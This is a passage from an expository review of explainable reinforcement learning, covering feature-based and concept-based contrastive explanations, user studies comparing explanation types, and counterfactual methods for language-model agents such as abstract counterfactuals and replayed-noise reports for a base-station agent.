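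Reward decomposition is a special case in which the features are the reward components and C adds them up. ESP is more flexible because the features don't have to be rewards, so it also works for a game that gives a reward only for winning.

### Dividing a preference among the features

If C is a weighted sum, each feature contributes its weight times the difference between the two actions. But if C is a neural network, the effect of one feature can depend on the others. Lin and colleagues handle this with integrated gradients, a method first developed to measure how much each input matters to a network. It starts from the predicted sums for the less preferred action, b, moves in a straight line to those for the preferred action, a, and averages how sensitive C is to each feature along the way:

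θᵢ = average of ∂C/∂xᵢ on the line from Q_F(s, b) to Q_F(s, a)

Q(s, a) − Q(s, b) = Σ θᵢ × (difference in feature i)

For example, suppose the robot predicts two features, the time T in minutes and the number of slips n. It predicts 5 minutes and 0.1 slips for the road, and 4 minutes and 0.3 slips for the bridge. It has also learned that slips are worse on longer trips, with C = −T(1 + 2.5n). The road is then worth −6.25 and the bridge −7, so the road leads by 0.75.

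The average sensitivities here equal the sensitivities halfway along the line, where T is 4.5 and n is 0.2. Each extra minute lowers the value by 1.5, and each extra slip lowers it by 11.25. The road takes one minute more, which contributes −1.5, and has 0.2 fewer slips, which contributes +2.25. Together they add up to 0.75.

Lin and colleagues call an explanation sound if its contributions add up to the gap between the action values. This fixes the total but not how it is divided among the features. Changing the slips first and then the time would give contributions of +2 for slips and −1.25 for time, while the opposite order would give +2.5 and −1.75. Integrated gradients gives a reasonable compromise. Slips have the larger contribution in all three cases, but when two features matter about equally, the choice of method could decide which seems more important. With many features, the list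 can be shortened to a minimal sufficient explanation, as in reward decomposition.

### Does it make the agent worse?

Lin and colleagues tested ESP on *Lunar Lander*, *Cart Pole* and *Tug of War*. In *Cart Pole*, the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. *Tug of War* is a two-player game that they built in *StarCraft II*. Each player has a base in each of two lanes and buys buildings that produce soldiers, and the first to destroy an enemy base wins. An agent may have thousands of purchases to choose from, and the only reward is for winning.

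They compared ESP with two ordinary deep Q-learning agents. One used a plain network, and the other had the same two-part structure as ESP but no feature training. They trained each agent ten times and report the results as learning curves, without a table of final scores.

| Task | Features in the ESP agent | Result against the ordinary agents |
|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | 8 or 12 | No significant difference by the end |
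| Lunar Lander | 8 in the main version | No significant difference by the end |
| Tug of War | 17 or 131 | As good or better |

The 17-feature agent consistently won almost 100% of its games in *Tug of War*, though against a single training opponent. The ordinary agent with the same structure never learned to play when it had to pass everything through 17 unnamed numbers. A bottleneck this narrow therefore did not prevent learning when the features were well chosen. In simulations, the predicted sums were also close to the true ones by the end of training.

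The explanations exposed some faults. In one *Cart Pole* state, the cart was near the right edge and the agent pushed it left, mainly because of the cart's position. Lin and colleagues then tried the mirror image, with the cart near the left edge. The agent pushed left again, towards the edge, because the pole's angle affected its action values more than the cart's closeness to the edge did. The agent had probably seen too few such situations in training.

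In *Tug of War*, the agent faced a large attack in the bottom lane and had enough money to defend itself, but it bought only one building there and lost. The biggest factor in this choice was the damage it predicted in the top lane from its Banelings, one of the three kinds of soldier. The agent also predicted that a larger purchase would save the bottom base, but gave this less weight. It hadn't trained against this opponent, and its training opponent had never beaten it with such an attack.

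### Concepts that users supply

Designers choose the features in ESP and may describe them in terms the user wouldn't use. Sreedharan and colleagues start from the user's own concepts. Their method works with an already trained agent, as long as a simulator of its environment is available. The user proposes a different plan, and the system shows that this plan would fail or have a higher cost than the agent's.

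In *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game of ladders, ledges and enemies, a user might ask why the character jumps over a skull instead of walking left. Walking left fails, and the system looks for a condition that this action needs and that is missing:

1. It lists every concept that is absent from the state where the plan fails.
2. It samples nearby states by random walks from states in the agent's plan or the user's.
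3. If the action works in a sampled state where a listed concept is also absent, the action doesn't need that concept, so the system removes it from the list.
4. It reports a concept that is left. If none is left, it reports that the list of concepts is incomplete.

Here the answer is that walking left is possible only when there is no skull on the left. If the user's plan would work but cost more, the system looks for concepts that give an action a high cost. It records the lowest observed cost of the action when those concepts are true, and reports, for example, that attacking with a skull on the left costs at least 500.

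The researchers wrote ten concepts for each of two *Montezuma's Revenge* screens. For two versions of *Sokoban*, a box-pushing puzzle, they asked 13 graduate students to play and describe what seemed relevant. The students supplied 25 distinct concepts for one version and 38 for the other, and the researchers used 18 and 32 of them. They also included the negation of every concept. The search found the correct explanation in every case they tried.

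However, the students supplied only descriptions. The researchers wrote a script for each concept to label the example states, which is possible in a game whose internal data are available. On the *Montezuma's Revenge* screens, each concept needed about 600 positive examples and twice as many negative ones, or about 18,000 labels for ten concepts. A person labelling one picture every two seconds would need ten hours for a single screen. Sreedharan and colleagues suggest building a shared database of common concepts for each kind of task, so that no single user has to do all the work.

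### Small classifier errors add up

The classifiers were right more than 99% of the time on average, but the simple search needs them to be almost perfect. Suppose a classifier misses a concept in 0.28% of the states where it is true. Over 500 states in which the action works, there is a 75% chance of at least one such mistake, and a single mistake removes the correct answer from the list. Sreedharan and colleagues saw correct answers disappear this way.

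They therefore replaced the list with probabilities. Suppose the action works in a state where concept c is true. If p is how often c is true in general, and q is the probability so far that the action doesn't need c, the new probability that it doesn't need c is

pq / (pq + 1 − q)

This version assumes a perfect classifier, while the full method allows for the classifier's known error rate. Suppose q, the probability that the action needs c, starts at 0.5. If c is true in half of states, ten successes raise q to 0.999. If c is true in 99.9% of states, ten successes leave q at about 0.50, because c would almost certainly have been true in those states anyway.

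This happened in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the system's confidence in the correct answer was only slightly above 0.5 for three of the four plans. It chose that answer because it had ruled out the others. Sreedharan and colleagues recommend withholding explanations below a chosen level of confidence, but a threshold of 0.6 would have withheld those three correct answers.

In their first user study, 19 of 20 people preferred being told the missing condition to being told only which action had failed. For costs, 16 of 20 preferred the concept explanation according to the main text, but 14 according to the appendix. In another experiment, people played a *Sokoban* game in which they had to turn on a switch before pushing the box. The 23 players who received concept explanations finished in 44 seconds on average, while the 25 who saw highlighted images took 134 seconds, even though the highlights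 included the switch. Naming the switch in a sentence seems much more useful than highlighting it in a picture, but the experiment tested whether people learned the rules of the game, not whether they understood an agent.

### Having a program propose the features

Much of the work is naming and labelling, and a program can do some of it. Sreedharan and colleagues suggest using ready-made object recognition, along with tools that describe how the objects in a scene relate to one another. For the delivery robot's engineers, an object detector could identify a bridge in the picture. It may not report ice, though, because ice is a condition of the bridge and not an object. It also wouldn't predict a slip, which someone would still have to define.

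A sparse dictionary can also be used to find features inside the agent's own network. A program learns to rebuild the network's internal activity at each moment from a few entries in a large set. If one entry is active only when the bridge is icy, it is a candidate for "ice". The entries have no names, so a person or another program has to look at the states where each one is active and guess what they have in common. An engineer can test whether an entry matters by switching it off and seeing whether the agent acts differently. This doesn't test the name, so an entry labelled "ice" could still be responding to glare.

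A language model can propose names for features from a description of the task, or write code that computes them. The system for the four water tanks already used one to split the reward program into components. The model's output is fairly easy to check because the components have to add up to the original reward, but there is no such sum to check a new predicate against. A language model is also likely to suggest whatever usually matters in similar tasks, so it may miss the faults a developer most wants to find, which are often unusual.

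When no known concept explains a failure, Sreedharan and colleagues suggest that the program show the user which parts of the image seem important and ask the user to name the concept they represent. The search then tests the new concept like any other.

### When no feature names the reason

An explanation can't mention anything for which there is no feature. Suppose the delivery robot's designers had made features for time, energy and wear but had forgotten slips. The road is worse than the bridge by 1 on time and by 0.2 on energy, and better by 0.5 on wear, so the bridge is better by 0.7 on these three features. Yet the robot takes the road, which scores 1.3 higher overall. The difference of 2 shows that something is missing. But this check works only if the features are measured in units of reward and somebody adds them up. The lists of predicates that van der Waa and colleagues produce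 have no total, so they wouldn't show that the main reason was missing.

In an ESP agent, the contributions always add up, which can hide a missing feature. Without a feature for slips, the combining network could still learn to prefer the road, because it can identify each route by its duration. It would learn that a five-minute trip is worth −7.5 and a four-minute trip −8.8. The explanation could then be that the robot took the road because the road takes longer. The agent would perform perfectly, and the explanation would meet the definition of soundness. A customer would notice that this explanation is absurd, but could easily miss the error in a more plausible one, such as "because the road is farther from the river".

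Something similar may have happened in *Tug of War*. Lin and colleagues interpret the fatal purchase as a plan to save money for more buildings in the top lane. The agent's 17 features cover the damage each kind of soldier does to each base and how the game ends, but not money, so they inferred the plan from a feature about damage. A reader who didn't know the game well would probably have missed the plan. The 131-feature version does include money, but it was less stable in training.

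The search used by Sreedharan and colleagues can report that its concepts are incomplete only if it rules out every one. Suppose the robot fails to cross a footbridge because a gate is shut, and nobody has defined a concept for the gate. If there is a football match that day, "no match today" is among the absent concepts. Matches are rare, so the sampled crossings may all come from days without one. The search would then return the match as the reason the robot can't cross. Its confidence in that answer would be only slightly above 0.5, but the same was true of most of its correct answers for *Montezuma's Revenge*.

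Lin and colleagues defend hand-made features by arguing that they often exist already and that experts can supply the rest with reasonable effort. This is convincing for their three tasks, where the features came from variables in the game's code. It is less convincing for a robot that sees through a camera, because someone would have to build a reliable slip detector before the agent could learn to predict slips.

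### Evidence of a consequence, evidence of a reason

A feature can have a clear name and accurately predict a consequence of the agent's choice without being the reason for that choice. Suppose engineers train a separate network to predict slips for a robot that has already been trained. The network may correctly predict fewer slips on the road, even though the robot chose the road because it looked brighter on camera.

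A feature that the agent computes with is better evidence, because anyone can calculate how changing it changes the action value. In the example with C = −T(1 + 2.5n), the robot would have taken the bridge if it had expected fewer than 0.225 slips there. This is true even if its prediction of 0.3 was wrong, which makes the feature very useful for finding faults. An accurate predictor added to the *Tug of War* agent afterwards would have shown that its purchase led to defeat, but not that it had overvalued the top lane.

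The evidence still covers only the last stage of the decision. ESP doesn't show how the network arrived at 0.3 slips from a camera image, and the network may have been reacting to the streetlights. ESP also requires training the agent with the features from the start. Adding a feature later means changing both networks and retraining, which may produce an agent with a different policy from the one people asked about.

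Saulières finds the same choice between building readability in and adding it later in research on whole policies. Of the surveyed works, 54 learn a policy that is readable from the start and 34 fit a readable model to a finished one. Adding features later is enough for some questions. If a user asks why their own plan would fail, the answer is a fact about the environment, and anyone with the simulator can test it by trying the plan. Sreedharan and colleagues warn that this answer explains the agent's choice only if the agent reasons correctly from its model of the task, and that people may otherwise trust the agent more than they should.

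## Do the explanations help people in experiments?

An explanation can describe an agent correctly without helping people predict or correct the agent's behavior. Only experiments with people can show whether it helps, and researchers don't run many. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey of 74 papers on explainable reinforcement learning, of which 16 included a user study.

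These studies also measure different things. In some, participants say which explanation they like, while in others they predict the agent's next action, work out its aims or find a fault. Results often conflict between these measures, even within one study.

### Which explanations people prefer

In 2018, van der Waa and colleagues showed 82 people pairs of sample explanations for their grid with a forest, traps and a monster. The participants picked the explanation in each pair that better helped them understand the agent, and afterwards said which properties had guided their choices. They preferred explanations of the agent's strategy to explanations of a single action, and explanations with plenty of information to those with little.

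The preference for more information is some evidence against the argument that people like contrastive answers because they are short, but it comes from a pilot survey on a very easy problem. Van der Waa and colleagues point out that the best next move was usually obvious, so explaining it may have seemed trivial. They didn't test whether the preferred explanations improved people's predictions.

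Methods that search for counterfactual states usually favour one close to the original, which may not be the one people prefer. In a 2025 study of credit decisions, people preferred the closest counterfactual in only 63.81% of cases. This result may not carry over to agents, because loan applications are easier to compare than game images, and nobody seems to have run the same test on an agent's states.

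### Predicting and describing what the agent does

In 2019, Madumal and colleagues tested their causal explanations on 120 people in four groups of 30. Everyone watched five short clips of the agent playing the simplified *StarCraft II*. Three of the groups could also ask why the agent had taken an action, or why it hadn't taken another. Of these three, one received the causal explanations, one received a more detailed version of them, and one received simpler sentences that named a variable the action was likely to increase.

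The participants then watched eight new clips and predicted the agent's next action in each. A correct prediction earned 2 points, "I don't know" earned 1, and a wrong prediction earned nothing.

| Explanation | Average score out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Causal | 10.90 |
| Causal, more detailed | 10.20 |
| Variable that the action affects | 8.97 |
| None | 8.53 |

Answering "I don't know" every time would have scored 8, so the group without explanations had learned very little from watching. The averages hardly changed when Madumal and colleagues gave no points for "I don't know". With that scoring, the causal group made about 5.5 correct predictions out of eight, and the group without explanations made 4.2. The causal explanations were significantly better than both the simpler sentences and no explanation. The detailed version was not significantly better than either, so the extra detail didn't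 help.

It is hard to say how much of this gain came from contrast, because participants could ask "why" as well as "why not", and the causal explanations described chains of effects that the simpler sentences left out. A follow-up, *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), doesn't answer this question. It describes an experiment in which 30 people saw *StarCraft II* agents and wrote their own explanations of them, 240 in all. The experiment included a prediction task only to make participants think about the agent.

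In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) tested reward decomposition on 124 people at a university, none of whom had studied computer science or taken a course in AI. They built a small strategy game in which the agent must attack one of the objects on a map, gaining points for damaging enemies and losing points for damaging friends. At each of 14 decisions, participants predicted the target and then saw what the agent did. One group saw nothing else, while the other groups also saw saliency maps, bars showing how much reward of each type the agent expected from each attack, or both.

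At the end, the participants described in writing how the agent made its decisions, and the researchers scored these descriptions for accuracy. People who saw both kinds of explanation did significantly better than people who saw neither (p = 0.005). People who saw the reward bars, with or without saliency maps, also did significantly better than people who didn't see the bars (p = 0.012). The evidence that saliency maps helped was weaker (p = 0.086).

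The bars helped some people find a fault in the agent, which had learned to expect heavy penalties for damaging friends even when it was attacking an enemy. Eight of the roughly 60 people who had seen the bars noticed this, and nobody else did. Saliency maps seemed to help people notice that the agent behaved differently when it was about to die. Of the 15 people who noticed this, ten had seen the maps.

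The prediction results were less encouraging. Participants' success varied widely from one decision to the next, and Anderson and colleagues found no evidence that any group improved over the session. A person may be able to describe an agent's general approach and still not know what it will do in a particular situation.

Later work has supported reward bars more than saliency maps. Huber and colleagues report that in a 2021 study, saliency maps helped people no more than a selection of important states did. Septon and colleagues found in 2022 that adding reward decomposition to such a selection improved people's performance.

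### Working out what the agent wants

Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023) ran a similar test of what-if trajectories in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*. They trained three agents to drive on a simulated motorway. Each earned rewards for changing lanes, driving fast and keeping to the right-most lane, but in different proportions. Participants had to work out which of these rewards each agent prioritised.

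To make a what-if clip, the program forces the agent to take its second-best action and then lets it follow its policy again. The clip shows this path and the agent's real one together for seven steps. In the first study, 115 people each saw one type of explanation: clips, reward decomposition bars, both, or only a summary of the agent's normal driving. In the second, 49 people each saw every type except the summary.

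| Explanation | Share correct, first study | Share correct, second study | Satisfaction out of 7, first study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary only | 0.31 | Not tested | 5.40 |
| What-if clips | 0.42 | 0.40 | 4.90 |
| Reward bars | 0.45 | 0.48 | 5.06 |
| Clips and bars | 0.64 | 0.63 | 5.29 |

In both studies, combining clips and bars was significantly better than using either alone, and clips and bars did not differ significantly. Amitai and colleagues describe all three as better than random, but the sample question they print has only two possible answers, so guessing would score 0.5 on average. If all the questions had this form, only the combination beat guessing.

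The combination may work because clips and bars rule out different mistakes. An agent that favors the right-most lane has to change lanes to get there, so a clip of it moving right doesn't show whether it favors that lane or changing lanes. The bars show which of the two it expects more reward from. The combination helped most with an agent that favored both.

The bars may also have been less accurate than they could have been, because Amitai and colleagues based them on HRA, the method whose component values Juozapaitis and colleagues had found unreliable in 2019. In the clips, the two paths looked almost identical when the researchers picked states by the gap in action values, because the agent usually corrected the forced action at once. The researchers therefore picked states by how much the agent's prospects differed after seven steps. In a further experiment with ordinary states picked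 at random, only the combination helped participants on the less informative states.

A user who asks about an arbitrary moment may therefore get a much less useful clip than the participants did. Amitai and colleagues suggest forcing a sequence of actions instead of a single action, as a foil policy does.

### Learning from altered states

Olson and colleagues showed in 2021 that counterfactual states can help people identify a faulty agent. According to Huber and colleagues, users could tell the normal Space Invaders agent from the one that couldn't see its own cannon. Telling them apart takes little understanding of the agent's strategy, because people only have to notice that the cannon never changes in the images.

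In 2023, Huber and colleagues set a harder task with their three Pac-Man agents, one playing for the ordinary score, one for power pills and one for survival. Participants saw five important states for each agent and chose up to two objects that mattered most to its strategy. They scored a point for each agent if they chose the right object and no wrong one, for a maximum of 3. People in two of the three groups could also move a slider that gradually turned each state into a counterfactual one.

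| Group | People | Average score out of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| States only | 30 | 0.80 |
| Counterfactuals by Olson's method | 28 | 1.18 |
| Counterfactuals by Huber's method | 23 | 1.65 |

Participants scored significantly higher with Huber's images than with no images (p = 0.001) or with Olson's (p = 0.038). This is the best evidence so far that counterfactual states can help people understand an agent's strategy, although participants still missed nearly half the points.

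The way Huber and colleagues excluded participants may have exaggerated the benefit. They recruited 30 people for each group, then removed anyone who never looked at a counterfactual, wrote nonsense or finished much too quickly. This removed seven people from the group given Huber's images and none from the group without images. The group without images had no counterfactuals to look at, so nobody in it could fail the first check, and inattentive participants were more likely to remain.

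The score for Olson's images is puzzling because the agent seldom chose the intended action when shown them. Huber and colleagues had expected such images to mislead people and tested only for harm, so the apparent benefit is not established. If the benefit is real, even a wrong counterfactual may help by drawing attention to the objects that change.

Understanding the agents better didn't help people choose between them. When Huber and colleagues asked which of two agents would survive longer or score more points, the three groups did about equally well. Choosing requires knowledge of the game as well as the agents. An agent that takes risks to eat blue ghosts can outscore one that survives longer, but people often assume that the agent that survives longest will also score most.

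Later methods have had less thorough tests. In the 2023 version of their RACCER paper, Gajcin and Dusparic report that RACCER's counterfactuals helped people understand and predict an agent better than those from Huber's GANterfactual-RL. But RACCER's states always produced the desired action, while GANterfactual-RL's often didn't, so people may have benefited simply from seeing correct examples. In a 2024 study by Gajcin, Jeromela and Dusparic, users rated semifactual ("even if") explanations highly but didn't understand the agent significantly better.

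A single altered state may also be too little to learn from. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026), a study of AI-assisted decisions without a reinforcement-learning agent, compared four groups who received either no explanation, feature-importance scores, a single counterfactual value, or a range of values. Only the ranges significantly improved understanding and trust over no explanation.

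For the delivery robot, an explanation with a single value would be "It would have taken the bridge if the chance of a slip there had been 0.1", and one with a range would be "It would have taken the bridge at any chance below 0.17". Someone who knows the range can also predict what the robot will do at 0.15. The result suggests that programs that explain agents should try to report where the decision changes, though this is much harder for an image than for a single number.

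### When a complete description works better

The clearest result against contrastive explanations comes from a 2022 study by Narayanan and colleagues, which compared them with complete descriptions of a policy. Participants predicted how a player called Bob would move in a maze of 20 by 20 squares. Before the contrastive questions, they memorised the policy of another player, Alice, who goes up in the lower half of the maze, goes down in the upper half, and stays put if the way is blocked.

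Both kinds of explanation were decision trees. The complete tree gave Bob's action at the end of every branch. The contrastive tree gave it only where Bob's action differed from Alice's, and every other branch was labeled "same as Alice". Small trees had four or five end points, and large ones had nine or ten. The researchers tested all four combinations of size, always comparing two trees for the same policy.

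The researchers recruited 87 people and excluded 36 who couldn't answer the practice questions correctly in two attempts. The remaining 51 answered eight questions each, with instructions to put accuracy before speed. All but one could recall Alice's policy when asked halfway through the contrastive questions.

| Size of the trees | Correct with complete tree | Correct with contrastive tree | Response time | Rated difficulty |
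|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both small | 86% | 80% | No significant difference | Complete easier |
| Complete small, contrastive large | 83% | 72% | Complete faster | Complete easier |
| Complete large, contrastive small | 84% | 92% | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Both large | 90% | 80% | Complete faster | No significant difference |

None of the differences in accuracy was significant, and contrastive trees did not do significantly better on any other measure, even when they were half the size. In that case their accuracy was higher (92% against 84%), but with about 50 people the difference could easily be chance. A larger study might find a real advantage.

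The paper reports a p-value of 0.0074 in the main text and 0.000074 in the appendix for the difference in response time when both trees are large. The reported t-value of −4.33 fits the appendix figure for a sample of this size, so the main text probably has a misprint. The difference in response time is significant either way.

Complete descriptions may work better for small policies because a contrastive tree can't save the reader much effort. With at most ten end points, a person can follow the complete tree to an answer in a few steps, whereas with a contrastive tree they may also have to apply Alice's rule. If a policy has 500 branches and differs from a familiar one in only five, a contrastive description could be far shorter. Narayanan and colleagues also expect contrastive descriptions to do better once complete ones become too large to understand, but they tested only trees that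 fitted on a screen.

In their appendix, tree size had a significant effect for contrastive explanations but not for complete ones, so a large policy would favour contrast only if the list of differences stayed short. Having to refer to Alice's policy had no significant effect (p = 0.60). This counts against the idea that recalling her rule was the main problem, although having to keep it in mind could have slowed every answer.

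The experiment also leaves out much of what people want from a contrastive explanation. The researchers generated Bob's policy from random rules instead of training an agent, so he had no reward to pursue and no reason for his moves. The trees could show where he differed from Alice but not why. The result therefore applies to using contrast to shorten a description, and less to using it to explain a choice, as in "because the bridge is much icier than the road".

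Research on other kinds of agent has also found that contrastive explanations are shorter, but not that they improve people's understanding. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) reports that contrastive explanations were significantly shorter for programs built around explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. It examines separately whether people prefer them and whether they work. It also describes an experiment on self-driving vehicles by Omeiza and others, in which contrastive explanations led to no better understanding than ordinary "why" explanations, but people were significantly better at deciding who was accountable for a collision or near miss. Contrastive explanations may therefore help people more with judging a particular event than with learning how an agent generally behaves.

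### Feeling informed and being informed

People can be badly wrong about whether they understood an explanation, though asking them is much easier than testing them. Towers and colleagues showed this in 2025 with 100 people and four Ms. Pac-Man agents. One agent had learned to eat dots, one to eat energy pills and ghosts, one to survive, and one to lose a life as quickly as possible. For each explanation, participants had to say which of the four goals the agent was pursuing, so guessing would be right 25% of the time.

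The researchers compared four methods, none of which produces counterfactual states. Each participant answered four questions per method and rated how well the explanations helped them understand the goal.

| Explanation | Goals identified | Rated understanding, out of 5 | Correct when "very confident" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar moment from training | 53.0% | 3.56 | 60.3% |
| Forecast of rewards over 40 steps | 34.9% | 3.01 | 35.5% |
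| Description of the next action in words | 28.7% | 3.50 | 20.8% |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 3.23 | 24.4% |

People rated the description of the next action almost as highly as the video, although their accuracy with it was close to chance. They rated the reward forecast lowest, although it had the second-best results. More confident people were generally more accurate with the video, but people who were "very confident" with the description of the next action were right less often than chance, though this is based on only 48 answers.

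The forecast came second, but it did well mainly for the agent that was trying to die. Only that agent expected negative rewards, so people could identify its goal from the minus sign. For the other three goals, accuracy was close to guessing. Saliency maps led people towards particular wrong answers, and for every goal the most popular choice was incorrect.

The test favours explanations that show the future, because a goal such as survival takes many steps to become visible and a single move to the left fits all four goals. The description of the next action might do better if people had to check that one move. Towers and colleagues also say that some participants found the instructions confusing, and that the survey should have checked attention throughout. These faults could have lowered accuracy for every method, but they don't make the ratings more trustworthy.

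Earlier results are more varied than Towers and colleagues suggest. They say that earlier studies, including the one by Huber and colleagues, also found poor performance alongside high confidence. In Huber's study, however, people who saw no counterfactuals were more satisfied than people who saw Olson's (averages of 3.77 and 3.20 out of 5), although the first group scored lower on understanding. Huber's own images improved understanding but not satisfaction, possibly because of the visual artefacts or the effort of interpreting the images.

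Amitai and colleagues found the same mismatch. In their second study, 26 of the 49 participants ranked the combination of clips and bars last, although it gave the best results, and 28 ranked the clips first, although they gave the worst. Tiredness may have contributed to the combination's low ranking, because participants always saw it last, but one participant also called it "too confusing". In the first study, people who saw only summaries had the lowest scores and the highest average satisfaction, though the differences in satisfaction were not significant.

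In a 2019 study by Madumal and colleagues, participants rated causal explanations as more complete and satisfying than simpler sentences, and predicted the agent better. But they didn't report understanding the agent significantly better or trust it significantly more. The researchers suggest that the agent may not have been a trustworthy player. If so, increasing people's trust in it would have been harmful.

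So people can overrate an explanation that teaches them nothing and underrate one that helps. In the study by Amitai and colleagues, a designer who chose by ratings alone would have rejected the most effective explanation. Ratings still matter, because people may stop using an explanation that tires them. Amitai and colleagues suggest revealing information in stages and letting users decide how much to see at once.

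People can rate explanations higher even when they are more demanding. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), people answered questions about teams of agents on search-and-rescue missions, once with a new kind of explanation and once with an older one. They rated the new explanations higher on every measure of quality, though these could be more complex. The extra complexity had an obvious use, because the older explanations could leave out how the agents' tasks depended on one another.

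Some recent experiments come closer to debugging. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* describes a 2025 trial in which 70 people tried to identify what in an agent's surroundings had caused it to fail. It treats accuracy, satisfaction, trust and mental effort as separate outcomes, so a gain in one can't hide a loss in another. Most of these studies recruit online workers, who may need different explanations than developers and specialists do. *CausalXRL* (2026) recruited eight strategy-game players who averaged more than 1,000 hours of experience, and let them explore an agent's decisions alongside causal graphs. Eight experts are too few to measure how much an explanation improves people's judgement, though they can point out what is missing from it.

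## Do the methods work for language-model agents?

The agents in these experiments chose from a limited set of moves. A language-model agent reads and writes text, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Suppose a language model now controls the delivery robot. It reads a message about the frost, the bridge and the road, and writes "Take the road."

Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, define a language-model agent's state as its current prompt and the model's parameters. Its action is the string it writes, which may be the number of an option on a list or any other text. The foil in "why not the bridge?" is harder to define because it is a meaning that many strings share. For example, "Take the bridge", "Cross the river by the bridge" and "Avoid the road" could all express it.

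A language-model agent has an extremely large state space and just as many possible actions. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible texts of 1,000 tokens. The number of changed tokens is also a poor measure of how much the meaning has changed, since adding "not" reverses the meaning, while a paraphrase can change nearly every token and preserve it. The model also outputs next-token probabilities instead of action values, so reward decomposition has no action values to split.

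A language-model agent's state is easier to edit than a game image because it is already in words. Anyone can delete a sentence from the prompt, run the model again and read the result. The hard parts are choosing the edit and deciding what to hold constant, since the model picks its tokens partly at random.

### Replaying the same noise

Chatzi et al. and Ravfogel et al. applied the Gumbel-max model to this random choice, with one random number for each token in the vocabulary. To produce a token-level counterfactual, which is the text the model would have written after a different prompt, the program changes the prompt and reuses the random numbers. If the original numbers are unavailable, the program infers likely values from the original text, a step called abduction.

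Reusing the random numbers that led the model to sample a token makes it more likely to sample that token again, which is a problem if the token now means something else. Pona and colleagues imagine a text adventure in which the agent meets a bear in the woods and can face the bear (option 1), hide (option 2) or run away (option 3). The agent picks option 2. What would it have done if it had met a lion in the jungle, where option 2 is to face the lion and the other two are cautious?

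Suppose the model gives each option a probability of one third in both scenes. Reusing the same random numbers then selects option 2 again, so an agent that hid from a bear is certain to face a lion. If the jungle scene had a fourth option, it would have no saved random number.

Replaying free text has a similar weakness. Once an early word changes, the random numbers for later positions apply to a different sentence, so the replay may repeat some of the original words but be about something else.

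### Carrying over the meaning

Pona and colleagues' alternative, the abstract counterfactual, puts each action into a category that keeps its meaning from one scene to another, such as "cautious" or "courageous". The program then works in three steps:

1. Abduction: from the category of the observed action, it infers which values of the chance factor behind the category are likely.
2. Prediction: it uses those values in the new scene to find the probability of each category there.
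3. Mapping back: it turns the category into an action, favouring actions that fit the category and that the model is likely to choose anyway.

The third step uses Bayes' rule:

P(a′ | y′, s′) = P(y′ | s′, a′) P(a′ | s′) / P(y′ | s′)

Here s′ is the new state, a′ is a possible action in it and y′ is the category. In the example, the probability of a cautious action is two thirds in both scenes, so caution carries over. The two cautious options in the jungle each get a probability of one half, and facing the lion gets zero.

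This calculation applies the noise to the overall probability of each category, whereas the printed formulas apply it only to the labelling of an action that the agent has already chosen. With the printed formulas, the noise makes no difference if every option has a fixed label, and we would learn nothing about the lion from seeing the agent hide from the bear. The published results show an effect, so the researchers' program presumably works as in the example.

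The method needs only samples of the model's output, so it also works for commercial models whose internals are closed, though taking many samples is expensive. A person or another language model can choose the categories. Categories that are too broad leave out important differences, and ones that are too narrow are hard to interpret.

Pona and colleagues tested the method on two text-writing tasks. In the first, they altered a language model's internal activity to shift it from writing about men to writing about women, then had it continue short biographies. In the second, they replaced the last token of the prompt, then had the model continue Reddit comments. The table shows how often the most probable category differed from the original one.

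| Task and model | Categories | Token-level | Abstract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, GPT-2-XL | Professions | 40% | 4% |
| Biographies, GPT-2-XL | Proposed by a language model | 38% | 12% |
| Comments, GPT-2-XL | Emotions | 32% | 2% |
| Comments, GPT-2-XL | Proposed by a language model | 54% | 27% |
| Comments, Llama-3.2-1B | Emotions | 37% | 5% |
| Comments, Llama-3.2-1B | Proposed by a language model | 67% | 41% |

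The abstract method does better in every row, but the test measures what the method is designed to preserve. A low figure isn't always right, because a comment whose prompt ends in a different word might well express a different emotion. For the biographies, the researchers did check that the pronouns still changed about as much as under the token-level method.

The only test with an agent used *MACHIAVELLI*, a set of text adventures with labels for harmful or dishonest choices. Pona and colleagues present selected scenes instead of overall scores. In one scene, the agent had chosen an option that caused physical harm. The abstract method raised the probability of other harmful options, while the token-level method raised the probability of whichever option had the same number. The agent was a one-billion-parameter model, far smaller than the models people now use as agents.

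### What if the instruction had been different?

An agent's text usually triggers events outside the model, and these events have their own randomness. In *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?*, Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone (2026) study an agent that configures a mobile-phone base station. An operator types a request, the agent writes a settings file, the network runs, and the agent reports on data rates and delays. The operator then asks what the agent would have reported after a different request.

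To answer, the system reuses the saved random numbers behind the agent's text. It can't look up the network's random conditions, so a separate neural network infers them from the measured rates and delays. The system then gives the agent the new request, runs the new settings in a simulator under the inferred conditions, and has the agent write a new report. Token-level replay is probably safer here than in the jungle, because a settings file has a fixed format and its tokens mean much the same each time.

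Farzaneh and colleagues used a detailed emulator in place of a real network, which they could rerun with the same random seed to get the true answer. The replay's average error in the predicted data rate was 0.15, compared with 0.28 for a fresh run on the emulated network and 0.33 for a fresh run in the simpler simulator. They also used GPT-4 to pick which of the three reports was closest to the true one. It picked the replay in 92 of 100 cases, the fresh run on the emulated network in eight, and the fresh simulation in none.

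Any single report can be wrong, so the method can also return a set of reports, with a statistical guarantee limiting how often a set contains no acceptable report. It keeps generating reports, adds those that score well and differ enough from the ones already in the set, and stops when the best score is high enough. Three thresholds control this, and the researchers set them using cases with known answers. Suppose an operator wants 95% confidence that at most 10% of sets will lack an acceptable report. With 150 known cases, a single choice of thresholds passes if at most eight of the sets it produces lack one. Comparing many choices requires a stricter test, and if none passes, the method returns nothing. In the experiments, the failure rate stayed close to the chosen limit.

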